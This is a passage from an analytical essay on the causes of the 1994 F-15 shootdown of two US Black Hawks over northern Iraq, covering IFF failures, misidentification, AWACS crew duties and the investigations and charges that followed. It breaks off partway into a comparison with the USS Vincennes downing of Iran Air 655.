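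Both pilots then queried the contact with their IFF interrogators. Wickson got no reply in Mode I. In Mode IV, the encrypted mode, he got a momentary friendly reply, then nothing on two further attempts. May tried Mode IV once and got nothing. The Airspace Control Order named Modes II and IV as the primary means of identifying friendly aircraft inside the zone, but Wickson had specified Modes I and IV in his preflight briefing. The Board found that the helicopters were sending the correct Mode II codes for that day. The pilots' plan used Mode I instead, and the helicopters had the wrong setting for it.

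Meanwhile, the helicopters had reappeared on the AWACS. According to GAO, the Board found from the magnetic tape that intermittent friendly returns in Modes I and II began about seven minutes before the shootdown, at roughly 11:23. They grew more frequent over the next three minutes and were then continuous for two. In the last two minutes, the fighters and helicopters were so close together on the consoles that the crew could not have told their returns apart. The Virginian-Pilot's summary has the returns starting at 11:25, perhaps because the first ones were sporadic.

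The fighters made their second report at 11:25, from about 20 miles. This time the controller said that he too had a radar contact there. He did not mention any friendly aircraft, although the helicopters' returns were coming from the same place. Stars and Stripes (1994), summarizing the Board's report, noted that the AWACS crew never told the fighters about the IFF data in the target area. The returns were usable for about five minutes, from when they first appeared intermittently until the symbols merged, and were clearest in the last two minutes.

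Andrus wrote that the mission crew commander, the senior director and both controllers had access to this information, but that there was no evidence that they were aware of it, recognized it or responded to it. The tape shows what the radar aircraft received but not who was looking at the right part of a screen, and it is harder still to determine why nobody intervened.

### Three or four seconds

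The pilots got no consistent electronic answer, so they went in to look. The Black Hawks were flying at about 130 knots, some 200 feet above the floor of a deep valley. Wickson made only one pass, approaching at 450 knots and passing 1,000 feet to the side of them and 500 feet above.

He told GAO that he did not go lower or stay longer because he was worried about ground fire, flying into the terrain and a possible threat from other aircraft. He stayed high as long as he could and dropped down briefly, which he said gave him "between 3 and 4 seconds" to look. A plane at 450 knots covers about 760 feet a second, so he flew roughly half a mile in that time while steering a fighter near the ground.

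At his closest, he was about 1,100 feet from the nearer helicopter. A Black Hawk's fuselage is about 50 feet long, and at that distance it looks about as long as a one-inch object held at arm's length. On the same scale, a marking two feet wide would look about a twenty-fifth of an inch wide. A stationary observer with good eyes and plenty of time might make out such a marking, but Andrus concluded that neither pilot was likely to have detected the helicopters' markings at the speeds, heights and distances they flew.

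May passed higher than Wickson, about 1,500 feet above the helicopters, and told GAO he was not as close. He estimated that he looked at them for "between 2 and 3 seconds." He said that in hindsight they should have made another pass, but that he had been comfortable with the decision at the time.

Wickson judged the helicopters' type from what he saw of their outline, but he judged their nationality almost entirely from their location. He told GAO that he saw no Iraqi flag, that the helicopters were not behaving in a hostile way, and that he assumed they were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq. He conceded that Hinds there could have been Syrian or Iranian, so even a correct identification of the type would not have established whose helicopters they were. Andrus nonetheless wrote that Wickson had acted within the specified rules of engagement, while also finding that some aircrews'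 understanding of how to apply those rules had become oversimplified.

### "Tally two"

Wickson called "Tally two Hinds" over the radio. "Tally" means the pilot can see the target, and Hind is the NATO name for the Mi-24, a Soviet-built attack helicopter that Iraq flew. The zone controller replied "Copy Hinds" and asked the senior director whether he was listening. The senior director said he was but gave no instruction.

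The identification sounds less certain in Steve Davies's version, as published in The National Interest. Wickson calls "Hind," then "Hip," another Soviet-built helicopter, then "Hind" again, and at one point May says "Standby." If May did say that, he was telling his lead that he had no answer yet. GAO's account includes neither "Hip" nor "Standby," so they deserve less weight than the calls that appear in every version. But if Wickson did change his mind mid-call, he had good reason to want a second opinion.

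Wickson told May to confirm the identification, and after making his own pass, May answered "Tally two." Wickson had used the same two words to report his own sighting but had added the type of helicopter, which May left out. May later told investigators he had meant only that he saw two helicopters, not that they were Hinds. The Board concluded that Wickson could reasonably have understood the answer as agreement.

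Two pilots could therefore have understood the same phrase in opposite ways. The phrase was a poor answer to the question because it was true whether the helicopters were Hinds, Black Hawks or anything else, yet by the Board's account Wickson took it as an independent hostile call. "Unable to identify" would have been just as quick to say and would have avoided this misunderstanding.

The officers who investigated possible charges against May disagreed about whether his answer came too late to matter. The officer who conducted the first inquiry, like the Board, treated "Tally two" as the reply that led Wickson to proceed. A military judge then held a hearing and asked whether Wickson told the AWACS he was engaging before or after May replied. The judge reasoned that if the announcement came first, Wickson had relieved May of the duty to make his own identification. He thought that sequence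 was more likely and recommended dropping the charges. May had given the same account three times, first on a tape he made in the cockpit about 45 minutes after the shootdown, while Wickson had begun to play down how much he had needed May's confirmation.

The judge's account gives more reason to doubt that a second identification prevents mistakes. If the judge was right, the second identification had no influence on the decision, and May's silence about his uncertainty only removed the last chance to reverse it. If the Board was right, Wickson, the lead pilot, waited for a check and misread the result. The evidence GAO describes does not settle which account is correct, and Wickson's testimony had changed by the time the judge heard it. He testified under immunity, so his testimony could not be used against him, but immunity did not make his memory more reliable.

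The Airborne Command Element also heard the identification call. He testified that he had started working out a plan because he was considering whether Iraq was setting a trap, and that he did not think the pilots were committed to attacking yet. The speed of what followed surprised him, and he said he would have expected the pilots at least to state their intentions or ask for guidance.

The two fighters circled back behind the helicopters. At 11:30, according to The Virginian-Pilot's summary, Wickson queried the IFF once more and got no reply. He fired one missile from about four nautical miles and hit the trailing helicopter. The pilot of the other Black Hawk turned left and dived. About 20 seconds later, on Wickson's instruction, May hit it with one missile from about a mile and a half away. Nobody on either helicopter survived.

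According to Andrus, the AWACS crew did not learn that anything might be wrong until about 45 minutes later, when someone asked them to locate the Black Hawks. *Friendly Fire in Northern Iraq* (Bolger, 2022) recounts that the commander of the air rescue force in Turkey suspected a mistake sooner. He received an urgent call reporting that F-15s had shot down two Hinds, which he found odd because nobody had seen Hinds there for about two years and he knew that the Black Hawks were flying a mission in the same area. He asked the caller to compare the place and time with the helicopters' flight plan. When he learned that they were supposed to be near Irbil at about that time, he said, "Those were not Hinds…"

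Bolger, a retired Air Force officer, was writing 28 years afterwards. The commander had the advantage of knowing that something had already been shot down, and he had flown with the helicopter unit in the preceding days. Still, he reached the right answer without seeing the aircraft, using only how rarely Hinds appeared and where the Black Hawks were going. His call also shows that somebody in the task force's operations section could find the helicopters' approximate destination when asked. This is compatible with Andrus's finding that the staffs lacked timely, detailed plans, but it suggests that a rough plan existed and had never reached the pilots. The rescue crews arrived after sunset and saw an American flag in the cabin door window of the wreckage as they flew over the first site.

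### Fuel tanks, wings and the filmed re-creation

A Black Hawk is a transport helicopter and normally has no wings, but the ones in northern Iraq carried external fuel tanks on short wings beside the cabin doors so they could reach distant villages. A Hind has short wings as standard and carries weapons under them. Stars and Stripes illustrated the comparison, noting that a Black Hawk with the tanks fitted bears some similarity to the Hind. A pilot looking briefly from above and to the side saw a helicopter with stub wings and long objects attached to them.

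Recognition training made the resemblance more misleading because the Army's WEFT method begins with the wings, the one feature that the tanks had changed. Andrus found that neither pilot had received recent, adequate training in visual recognition and that they did not recognize the differences between a Black Hawk with tanks and a Hind with weapons. Nobody had told them that Black Hawks in the operation often carried the tanks. They also had not learned that the Iraqi color scheme was light brown and tan, while the Black Hawks were dark green. Color would have helped because it is easier to make out than a flag at a distance and at speed.

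The Black Hawks also had American flags on their doors, noses, bellies and fuel tanks. Both pilots looked down from above, so they could not see the flags on the bellies.

To test the approach, the Board commissioned a filmed re-creation in which an F-15 flew toward a Black Hawk at various heights, distances and angles. GAO lists the film among the Board's tests but does not report what it showed or whether Andrus based his conclusion about the markings on it. His conclusion is plausible from the geometry alone.

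A film of this kind can show which features are visible from a given position, and so whether a more careful pilot could have seen the flags at 1,000 feet or would have needed to come closer or slow down. It is much less useful for explaining why Wickson mistook the helicopter for a Hind, because viewers know it is a Black Hawk, can replay the film, and are not flying. To test the misidentification, the Board would have had to show both types, with tanks and with weapons, to pilots who did not know which they would see, and tell some of them beforehand that friendly helicopters were in the area.

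Wickson had reason to expect an enemy. He was supposed to be the first to enter the zone, the AWACS had said there was nothing there, and he had no steady IFF reply. He later said that he had no doubt when he looked and that a Black Hawk never crossed his mind. This fits the theory that people see what their briefing prepared them to see. It also fits a simpler explanation, that the stub wings would have misled anyone with poor training and three seconds to look.

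Expectation, the first explanation, does not easily account for May's report. He had the same briefing as Wickson and had heard the same radio calls, including Wickson's "Hinds," so expectation should have influenced him at least as strongly. He also had more reason than most pilots to know what a Hind looked like, since The National Interest notes that he was credited with a contentious Mi-24 kill three years earlier. Yet he did not see a Hind, perhaps only because he was farther away and had less time. On this evidence, expectation did not make both men see the same thing, although it may have made May readier to accept Wickson's identification.

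### The dispute over the missing IFF replies

The IFF failure attracted the most technical argument, and nobody has resolved it. Andrus treated the two modes separately. For Mode I, he had a definite explanation. The helicopters were using the code for outside the zone, the fighters were asking for the code for inside it, and so the fighters got no response. For Mode IV, he wrote that the cause could not be established and listed possibilities:

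- both pilots may have selected the wrong interrogation mode;
- both interrogators may have processed the helicopters' signals incorrectly;
- both helicopters' codes may have been loaded incorrectly;
- the two transponders, close together and using the same code, may have garbled each other's replies;
- mountains may have interrupted the line of sight to helicopters flying so low.

The Black Hawks' IFF equipment was on its normal frequency but had the wrong Mode I code. Their voice radios were on a different frequency from the fighters', so the helicopter crews could not hear the intercept. When the findings came out in July 1994, The Independent understandably confused the two problems, reporting that the helicopters' IFF system "had been set on the wrong frequency."

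GAO rejected the Mode I explanation. After the Board finished, an Air Force task force examined the F-15's system using the pilots' descriptions of their settings. It found that on some attempts the system should have displayed any Mode I or Mode II response, whatever code the helicopters sent. Wickson had testified about four attempts, but the Board's report cited only three. One of those three used such a setting, and so did the omitted attempt, which he made when he was closer to the helicopters and the AWACS was receiving friendly returns from them more and more often. If he described the settings correctly, the wrong code could not have kept him from getting a response on those two attempts. Andrus told GAO that the Board had included only the attempts it was certain about, because Wickson's statement on the day of the shootdown differed from his later testimony.

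If Wickson's testimony about his settings is accurate, GAO is right that the wrong code is not a sufficient explanation. In that case, a reply never reached his aircraft, the equipment failed to display it, or he did not notice it. The task force could not determine which, and GAO did not claim to know. If Wickson misremembered his settings, the Board's explanation could still be right.

Physical tests of the IFF equipment were largely inconclusive. Pilots who had flown the same two F-15s immediately before and after that mission reported no IFF problems. A few days later, testers found nothing wrong with Wickson's interrogator, but they found that May's could not display Mode IV signals from the test set. Two laboratories then took the components apart and reported no fault that would have affected performance. If May's set had the same trouble over Iraq, his one failed query gave no information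 about the helicopters. One helicopter's transponder was destroyed. The other had been switched on, but the laboratory could not tell whether it was fully working.

The Commander of the US Army in Europe objected to the suggestion that the Army crews had loaded their codes incorrectly. He said nothing in the Board's report supported it, and the US Commander in Chief in Europe agreed. The wording stayed in the report, with his complaint attached. Wickson's account supports the objection, since a helicopter with the wrong key loaded should not give a valid Mode IV reply even for a moment.

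That momentary reply matters most in the dispute for anyone weighing the evidence as the pilot should have. On the day of the shootdown, Wickson reported a positive Mode IV response. Nine days later, he told the Board that it had lasted only a second and called it a system anomaly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a friendly aircraft fails to answer one query in ten and that an enemy produces a false friendly reply to one in a thousand. The one friendly reply divides the odds that the aircraft is hostile by 900. If the three later failures (two of Wickson's and one of May's) are independent, each multiplies those odds by about ten, so together they almost exactly cancel the reply. If a single cause, such as a mountain ridge, produced all three, they count as one failure, and the odds are still about 90 times lower than before the first query.

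Most of the causes on Andrus's list would have affected several queries at once, so the second calculation is closer to the situation he described. A pilot in flight could not have done this calculation, but he could have noticed that one encrypted friendly reply and several unanswered queries did not show that the helicopters were hostile. The Defense Department agreed with GAO that the differences between GAO's findings and the Board's would not have changed Andrus's conclusion, since in both accounts the last steps were the lead pilot's wrong identification and the wingman's failure to say that he had not identified the helicopters himself.

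## Explanations of why nobody stopped the 1994 shootdown

Captain Wickson fired eight minutes after he first reported an unknown contact and about two minutes after he called it a Hind. At least six other people had the information or the authority to interrupt him: his wingman May, the two controllers, their senior director, the mission crew commander and the Airborne Command Element. None did. Later accounts mostly agree on this sequence but disagree about which failure explains it, and so about what needed to change.

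### Bad guidance or two careless crews

General Andrus described a chain of events. The task force headquarters gave its components unclear guidance, and they misunderstood who was responsible for what. Nobody integrated the Army's helicopter flights with the Air Force's. The AWACS crew then made its own mistakes, Wickson misidentified the helicopters, and May, who had not identified them, did not tell him so.

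Eflein traces the early causes of the shootdown to the operation's orders. The plan in force in 1994 dated from July 1991 and made the ground force commander responsible for coordinating helicopter flights. He and his troops left that September, and nobody took over the task or updated the plan. As a result, the daily Air Tasking Order gave no times for routine helicopter flights. The flow sheet that fighter pilots carried on their kneeboards omitted the helicopters.

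An Air Force task force of more than 120 people reached a narrower conclusion in September 1994. According to GAO, the task force found two breakdowns in crew performance: the AWACS crew did not give the pilots an accurate picture, and the pilots misidentified the target. It judged that the shootdown did not indicate a larger Air Force problem, and it recommended retraining and recertifying every AWACS crew. The conclusions differ partly because Andrus examined one operation, while the task force wanted to know whether others were at risk. But retraining crews would not have given the helicopters a proper place in the schedule.

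Eflein cites testimony that many AWACS crew members thought they did not have to check the encrypted IFF mode of helicopters entering Iraq, although the rule covered all aircraft. Carelessness on one morning cannot explain such widespread confusion, but faulty guidance can. But the guidance had been poor for most of three years, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff counted over 50,000 flight hours in that time without a major accident, so something else must have been different on April 14. That day, the helicopters were flying deeper into the zone than usual, and the AWACS crew was on its first mission together.

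### The call the pilots did not make

The pilots had a standing duty to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft to the Airborne Command Element, who could call it off. GAO criticized the Board for leaving this duty out of its report. The Board's senior legal advisor replied that the Board had known of the rule and that the pilots had read it, but had not considered their failure to report a significant cause. The Airborne Command Element already knew about the intercept, the pilots had reason to believe he was listening, and he did not intervene. The advisor added that calling him "may not have been common practice" by then.

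This reply assumes that overhearing a conversation has the same effect as being asked a question, but the Airborne Command Element's testimony suggests it does not. He expected the pilots to state their intentions or ask for guidance before they attacked, which was roughly the call that the order required. If the pilots believed he was listening, they could have taken his silence to mean he had no objection.

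The sources disagree about whether the pilots also needed permission. Eflein writes that they did not need clearance from the AWACS before engaging, and May testified that the rules cleared them to destroy an Iraqi helicopter north of the 36th parallel. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, fault Wickson for not waiting for the Airborne Command Element's approval, but also report that some pilots thought the decision was their own when a threat was imminent. The passages that GAO quotes from the Airspace Control Order fit Eflein's reading better. They required a prompt report and made the Airborne Command Element's direction final, but did not require pilots to wait for an answer. Unless another rule did, the Airborne Command Element could stop the pilots only by intervening before they fired.

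The Board had also cited as fact a former air component commander's statement that the Airborne Command Element had no decision-making authority. GAO learned that the Board accepted the statement because it believed that all authority over the air operation stemmed from the commander. The former commander, who had left the post several days before the shootdown, also testified that decisions about anything out of the ordinary should go up to the director of operations or higher, but the Board's report omitted this testimony. His two statements are consistent if he thought of the Airborne Command Element as a relay. The director of operations disagreed, telling both the Board and GAO that he had delegated time-sensitive decisions to that officer, but the pilots should have reported under either view.

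GAO found it difficult to predict whether a report to the Airborne Command Element would have saved the helicopters. If Wickson had called him when he first reported the contact, there would have been eight minutes to reach the Mission Director on the ground, where somebody could have looked up the helicopters' destination, but only about two minutes if he had waited until he identified them as Hinds. The Airborne Command Element might also have had nothing useful to add. Friendly symbols had appeared on his screen that morning, but when the pilots asked him for news just before entering the zone, he had none to give.

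### Haste, rivalry and the order to break off

Officials of the operation told GAO there was no reason to hurry. The helicopters were flying away from the Kurdish security zone. The Mission Director said the fighters could have returned to Turkish airspace, refueled and still caught the helicopters before they crossed the 36th parallel.

The task force commander blamed competition with the F-16 pilots, who had made the operation's only fighter kill and all of the kills in Bosnia. Two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s, and he believed that the F-15 pilots would have lost time, and with it their chance, by involving the chain of command. Scott Snook, an Army officer with a doctorate in organizational behavior, gives other reasons in his book *Friendly Fire* (2000). According to Leveson and colleagues, he argues that peacetime pilots rarely get an opportunity for combat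 and that training makes fighter pilots' defensive responses almost automatic.

Each of these motives would have led to the same quick shot, so the speed of the attack does not show which one caused it. Wickson said he feared ground fire and the terrain, which explains why he looked only briefly but not why he then fired. The officials who spoke of rivalry and poor discipline were not neutral either. The task force commander received a letter of admonition over the shootdown and lost his command.

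Their best evidence was that about a week before the shootdown, F-15 pilots ignored several calls from an Airborne Command Element to break off an intercept. The officer told GAO that several F-15 pilots, including the ones he had stopped, asked him that evening whether he was a "combat player" and whether officers in his position were too conservative. The F-15 representative complained at the next meeting of detachment commanders, where the director of operations told him to follow the order as written. GAO could not establish whether May, who commanded the F-15 detachment, attended the meeting. Officials said that the incident and the director's instruction were well known among the fighter crews, but the Board never learned of the instruction.

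In late February or early March, before the shootdown, the air staff held a safety meeting about midair close calls, unsafe takeoffs and unsafe refueling. The task force commander had also asked several times for an experienced F-15 pilot on his staff, but the commander of the 17th Air Force told him that none could be spared.

The break-off incident shows that some F-15 pilots did not readily obey the Airborne Command Element, which is the opposite of excessive deference. It also shows that this officer could stop an attack if he had time to repeat his order. On April 14, the two minutes between the identification and the first missile might not have been enough for a similar argument.

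### What the AWACS crew thought its job was

Snook asks why the pilots misidentified the helicopters, why the AWACS crew failed to intervene, and why the task force had not integrated the helicopters into its operations. In the chapter headings listed by the bookseller Fishpond, he attributes the AWACS crew's failure to a weak team and diffuse responsibility. He calls the underlying error "The Fallacy of Social Redundancy," the belief that several people watching the same thing must be safer than one.

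Leveson and colleagues supply much of the evidence that the team was weak. It had trained together in only one of the two required simulator sessions, and some members missed that one. The session used outdated maps and rules of engagement, and it did not list Black Hawks as friendly participants. Two experienced staff members flew along to help new crews with local procedures, but one was taking a break in the galley and the other was reading and napping in the rest area.

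Responsibility for the helicopters was also unclear. The surveillance section told investigators its area was south of the 36th parallel and that the controllers tracked and identified everything north of it. The controllers said surveillance was responsible for unknown aircraft everywhere. Air Force regulations supported the controllers' account, but a contact north of the parallel could go unexamined while each section left it to the other.

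The Los Angeles Times article *'Multiple Errors' Cited in Iraq Copter Tragedy* (1994) reported the Pentagon's finding that controllers who knew the helicopters were American did not tell the colleagues overseeing the F-15s. Even the en route controller did not know how far the helicopters had gone. Their pilots had told him they were bound for "Lima," the code name for Irbil, which he did not recognize or look up. He assumed they would stay near the border, as helicopters usually did. After the shootdown, he found the list of code names in the surveillance section.

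The zone controller knew more. Eflein writes that he was unaware of the helicopters' radio calls, but he had asked to remove their symbols from the display a minute before the fighters' first report, so he knew there had been helicopters. When the fighters reported the contact again, he answered "hits there," which means a plain radar return. Eflein says he may actually have had IFF returns at that spot, in which case the correct answer would have been "paints there," which tells pilots that the aircraft is giving a friendly reply.

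Snook attributes part of this gap to a failed computer terminal, which hampered communication between the two controllers. Leveson and colleagues doubt this because crews normally left helicopters with the en route controller even when the two controllers sat side by side, so a working terminal would not have produced a handover. They acknowledge that controllers sitting together might have mentioned the helicopters informally, but nobody can say whether these two would have. The objection is sound about the handover. It also limits the weak-team explanation, since a more practiced crew would probably have followed the same custom.

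### Drift from the rules, and rules that never matched

Snook ties his three levels together with "practical drift," which his publisher defines as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure." The clearest example is the handover at the border, where the en route controller was supposed to pass an aircraft to the zone controller. Helicopters usually stayed close to the border and soon came back, so following the rule would have meant two handovers for a short trip. Leveson and colleagues think that crews probably stopped bothering because it was inefficient. The shortcut saved work on most flights and became dangerous only when helicopters flew deep into the zone.

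Drift explains less about some of the other departures. It implies that practice once matched the rule, but other Black Hawk pilots said nobody had ever told them that their Mode I code was wrong inside the zone. Accounts also differ on why helicopters entered before the fighter sweep. Leveson and colleagues describe an official exception that nobody passed on to the fighter pilots, whereas Eflein found that Army pilots and AWACS crews did not know the rule applied to helicopters. Neither account describes gradual drift. In the case of the 1991 plan, an order changed the organization, but the written procedure was not updated to match.

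Leveson and colleagues use a broader model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats an accident as a failure to enforce safety constraints. The analyst first lists who controls whom, from the top commanders down to the pilots, and states what each level must ensure. Pilots, for instance, must know who is in the zone, and commanders must ensure that the services' procedures fit together. The analyst then examines whether people at each level gave adequate instructions, understood the situation correctly, and received feedback that would have corrected any misunderstanding.

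The F-15s had anti-jamming radios and the Black Hawks did not. The Airspace Control Order listed several types of aircraft that F-15 pilots had to contact in an ordinary radio mode, but Black Hawks were not on the list. Moving the helicopters to the zone's frequency would therefore not have been enough to let the crews talk to each other. The task force commander testified that his staff had described leaving the helicopters on the en route frequency as a safety measure, because of their radios, but nobody had coordinated that precaution with the fighters' procedures.

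The same commander also got misleading feedback. He flew F-16s and saw the Black Hawks' schedules at F-16 briefings, so he assumed that every squadron received them. The F-16 squadron had them only because its leader had made a special effort to get them, since his pilots sometimes flew low. The F-15 pilots never flew such missions, and their squadron's leader had not sought the schedules. The two squadrons had the same poor guidance but different information, which is the closest the case comes to a controlled comparison. It suggests that getting the schedules to everyone might have prevented the shootdown without repairing the whole command structure.

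STAMP is less helpful for ranking causes. Leveson and colleagues list many flaws, but an analyst who examined a safe operation as closely would probably find many there too. The method can show that a constraint went unenforced, but analysts need further evidence to show that enforcing it would have changed the outcome.

### How much was deference to rank

May might have stayed silent because he deferred to Wickson's role as flight lead. The military judge who reviewed the charges thought Wickson had probably relieved May of the duty to identify the helicopters himself. Fear of a superior is a poor explanation, because May was a lieutenant colonel and commanded the squadron in which Wickson was a captain.

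May's testimony also suggests that he was not holding back an objection. According to Eflein, he believed the helicopters were Hinds and saw nothing to make him doubt Wickson's call. He deferred to his colleague's judgment but failed to say that his belief rested on it, so his reply to Wickson sounded like a second identification. May was accused of negligent homicide, so he had good reason to say that he had trusted his lead, and one version of the radio exchange has him saying "Standby," which hints at some uncertainty. But none of these accounts reports that he believed the helicopters might be friendly.

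Rank may have worked the other way. A captain who hears "Tally two" from his own commander may be more inclined to accept it without asking exactly what the commander has seen. Neither GAO nor Eflein reports testimony from Wickson that this happened, so it is conjecture.

In wartime, the Airborne Command Element was a colonel or a general. In Provide Comfort, a lieutenant colonel and three majors rotated through that job and the Mission Director's, so the Airborne Command Element ranked no higher than May. He might have hesitated to call off fighter pilots after the complaints of the previous week, or he might have felt secure because the director of operations had commended his colleague for doing it. His testimony supports neither idea. He said he did not think the pilots were committed yet, and his concern about an Iraqi trap suggests that he had accepted Wickson's identification. Wickson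 then reported that he was "engaged." The AWACS crew could not tell from this, Eflein notes, whether the fighters were attacking or defending themselves, and interrupting a pilot who is defending himself could get him killed.

An exchange aboard the AWACS looks most like deference to rank. After Wickson's call, the zone controller, a second lieutenant, asked the senior director, a captain, whether he was listening. The controller may have been passing a doubt upward in the indirect way that juniors often do, or he may only have wanted his superior to hear important news. The senior director said yes and did nothing more. At his court-martial, he argued that he did not know the helicopters were friendly because his scope had not identified them as such. He did not claim that he lacked the standing to speak. He explained that the crew had dropped the helicopters' symbol because they thought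 the helicopters had landed and wanted to keep the display accurate for commanders on the ground, who saw it too.

If fear of rank had kept people quiet, it should have left some trace, such as a doubt shared with a colleague but not with a superior. In these accounts, nobody recognized the contact as Black Hawks and kept quiet. There is plenty of evidence of unclear duties and mistaken beliefs about where the helicopters were. On this evidence, confusion explains most of the silence aboard the AWACS, and trust in Wickson's eyesight explains most of the rest. But the evidence may be biased in that direction, because an officer facing charges would have been much safer saying he had not understood his responsibilities than saying he had known the truth and been afraid to speak.

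### Charges and their effect on the evidence

The Air Force investigated 14 officers. GAO told a House subcommittee in 1998 that one was court-martialed and acquitted, one received nonjudicial punishment, nine received administrative letters, and three faced no adverse action. The court-martial tried the AWACS senior director for dereliction of duty. An inquiry officer charged May with negligent homicide and dereliction of duty, but the Air Force later dropped the charges. Wickson, who had made the wrong identification and fired first, was not charged but received a letter of reprimand. In August 1995, the Air Force Chief of Staff decided that some of the officers' performance evaluations had ignored their failures. He barred both pilots from aviation service for three years and three AWACS officers from controlling aircraft for at least three.

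Legal responsibility is a poor guide to the causes of the shootdown. The officer who investigated the AWACS crew advised against negligent homicide charges because he considered the pilots' misidentification an independent and unforeseeable event. That may have been legally sound, but the crew's duties included identifying unknown aircraft, and the operation had procedures to slow pilots down because someone had foreseen such mistakes.

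The prospect of charges also affected what witnesses were willing to say. Air Force safety investigators promise witnesses confidentiality. The task force commander began a safety investigation on the day of the shootdown, but it ended when the Secretary of Defense ordered an accident investigation. The public could see the findings of that investigation, and its evidence could support disciplinary action. Leveson and colleagues say that the threat of court-martial makes it impossible to determine exactly how the surveillance section and the controllers divided their duties. The Defense Department also refused to let GAO interview the officers who investigated the charges and decided what to do about them.

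Hindsight also complicates these explanations. An official familiar with the investigations told GAO that over 130 separate mistakes were involved, but nobody made a similar count for an ordinary day. There were probably missions on which crews made many of the same mistakes and nobody died, and those would be a better test of which safeguards mattered. Leveson and colleagues cite a book about the shootdown by Joan Piper, whose daughter died in it. The book describes testimony by helicopter pilots, who had complained in October 1993 that fighters were locking their radar onto Black Hawks too often. None of those encounters ended in a shot, but these accounts do not explain why.

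## Warship investigations: USS Vincennes in 1988 and USS Gettysburg in 2024

The F-15 pilots over Iraq had a few seconds to look at their targets, but nobody aboard USS Vincennes in 1988 or USS Gettysburg in 2024 could see the aircraft they fired on. Both crews had to judge from displays and from what their shipmates told them. Both ships were US cruisers of the same class and carried versions of Aegis, a combat system that connects a long-range radar, IFF interrogators, computers and missiles. The Vincennes crew shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The Gettysburg crew shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier they were protecting and narrowly missed another.

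Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Vincennes investigation, had unusually good evidence. He sent the ship's magnetic tapes to a naval laboratory in Virginia, where technicians reconstructed the airliner's flight, its IFF replies and most of the operators' button presses, second by second. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Fogarty could therefore compare what witnesses remembered with the data their consoles had received. The technicians could not recover what the captain and his two senior advisers had called up on their consoles.

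### Iran Air 655 as the ship recorded it

On July 3, 1988, the Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery were fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. At 06:47 GMT, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. Iran had moved at least one F-14 fighter there eight days earlier, and commanders had warned the ships about possible attacks over the July 4 weekend. The task force had told crews to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy," so the airliner received that label before anyone had evidence about it.

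The flight was routine. It climbed steadily toward 14,000 feet and stayed inside an airway 20 miles wide, a little over three miles from the centerline. The ship's main system attached only one IFF reply to it, code 6760 in Mode III, the mode civilian airliners use. During the gunfight, the Vincennes had moved to within a mile of the airway's centerline, so almost any airliner on that route would have flown nearly straight at the ship.

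| GMT | Range (nautical miles) | Recorded by the ship | What crew members reported or later recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 feet, 334 knots, Mode III only | Identification supervisor reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:52 | 25 to 20 | 8,400 feet at 25 miles, climbing | A tracking operator recalls that the aircraft began to descend |
| 06:53 | 15 | About 11,000 feet, climbing | An air controller recalls 7,700 feet |
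| 06:54 | 12 | 12,370 feet, 380 knots, climbing | Identification supervisor recalls 7,800 feet, 445 knots, descending |

Captain Will Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later and hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, eight nautical miles away. Seven minutes and eight seconds had passed since the radar first detected it.

### How an airliner became an F-14

The crew believed the aircraft was an F-14 largely because of one IFF reading. At about 06:50, the identification supervisor saw code 1100 in Mode II on a separate IFF display and announced it over an internal voice circuit. Mode II is a military mode, and the ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used that code. The manufacturer had never delivered an Airbus with Mode II equipment.

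Fogarty concluded that the supervisor had matched the reply to the wrong aircraft. The supervisor had selected the airliner's track at takeoff and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved with the airliner, but the area from which the display accepted replies stayed over Bandar Abbas because operators had to move it by hand. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far along the surface, so a military aircraft parked on the airfield could have sent the reply.

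The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who monitored air contacts, interrogated the aircraft again after this report and got only Mode III, but he still reported the aircraft to other ships as an F-14. Another crew member added an F-14 tag to the large screen that the senior officers watched, and the force air warfare officer, Rogers's main adviser on air threats, told the task force commander that an F-14 was approaching. Several people believed that the ship's signals intelligence section had reported F-14s. A sailor in that section denied it, but Fogarty thought the section had probably given the first alert.

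The label then affected the warnings. In later calls on the military distress frequency, the crew addressed an "Iranian fighter" and then an "Iranian F-14." An airliner's pilots would have ignored these calls even if they had been listening. The crew also called on the international civilian frequency, addressing an unidentified aircraft by its course, speed and position, but Fogarty thought the pilots were probably too busy with takeoff and air traffic control to monitor that frequency. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the area had issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners, so their crews had little chance to learn how often an airliner failed to reply.

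Rogers later listed 16 indications that had led him to fire. Some would have been just as true of an airliner leaving Bandar Abbas for Dubai: the aircraft flew toward him, was lower than a cruising airliner, and did not answer. Such evidence has a likelihood ratio near 1, so by Bayes' rule even several of these facts together should have added little to his estimate that the aircraft was hostile. Other indications, including the military IFF code and the descent, came from mistaken reports. The recent F-14 deployment and the warnings of an attack justified a higher prior probability of a threat, but they were not evidence about this particular aircraft.

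### The doubts aboard the Vincennes and the Sides

At about 06:51, three minutes before the launch, an officer in the combat information center saw the aircraft slowly climbing, jumped up and told Rogers and the force air warfare officer that it was a "possible COMAIR," meaning a commercial airliner. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. Rank and fear did not keep the officer quiet, but the investigators' timeline does not show anyone following up his suggestion.

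Rogers was also directing the gunfight. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to aim the other had thrown books and loose equipment around the room. He kept his own display on the gunboats and relied on the force air warfare officer, who sat beside him, for the air picture. That officer also had to report to the task force by radio. Under this arrangement, an inexperienced officer supervised the operators who tracked aircraft. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and reviewed the report, thought the arrangement had removed a check on those operators' reports.

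Rogers gave some weight to evidence against an attack. The task force commander had agreed that Rogers could fire at 20 miles if the aircraft ignored warnings, but he waited because his ship had detected no fighter radar from it. F-14s could fly with their radar off, so the lack of a signal did not rule one out.

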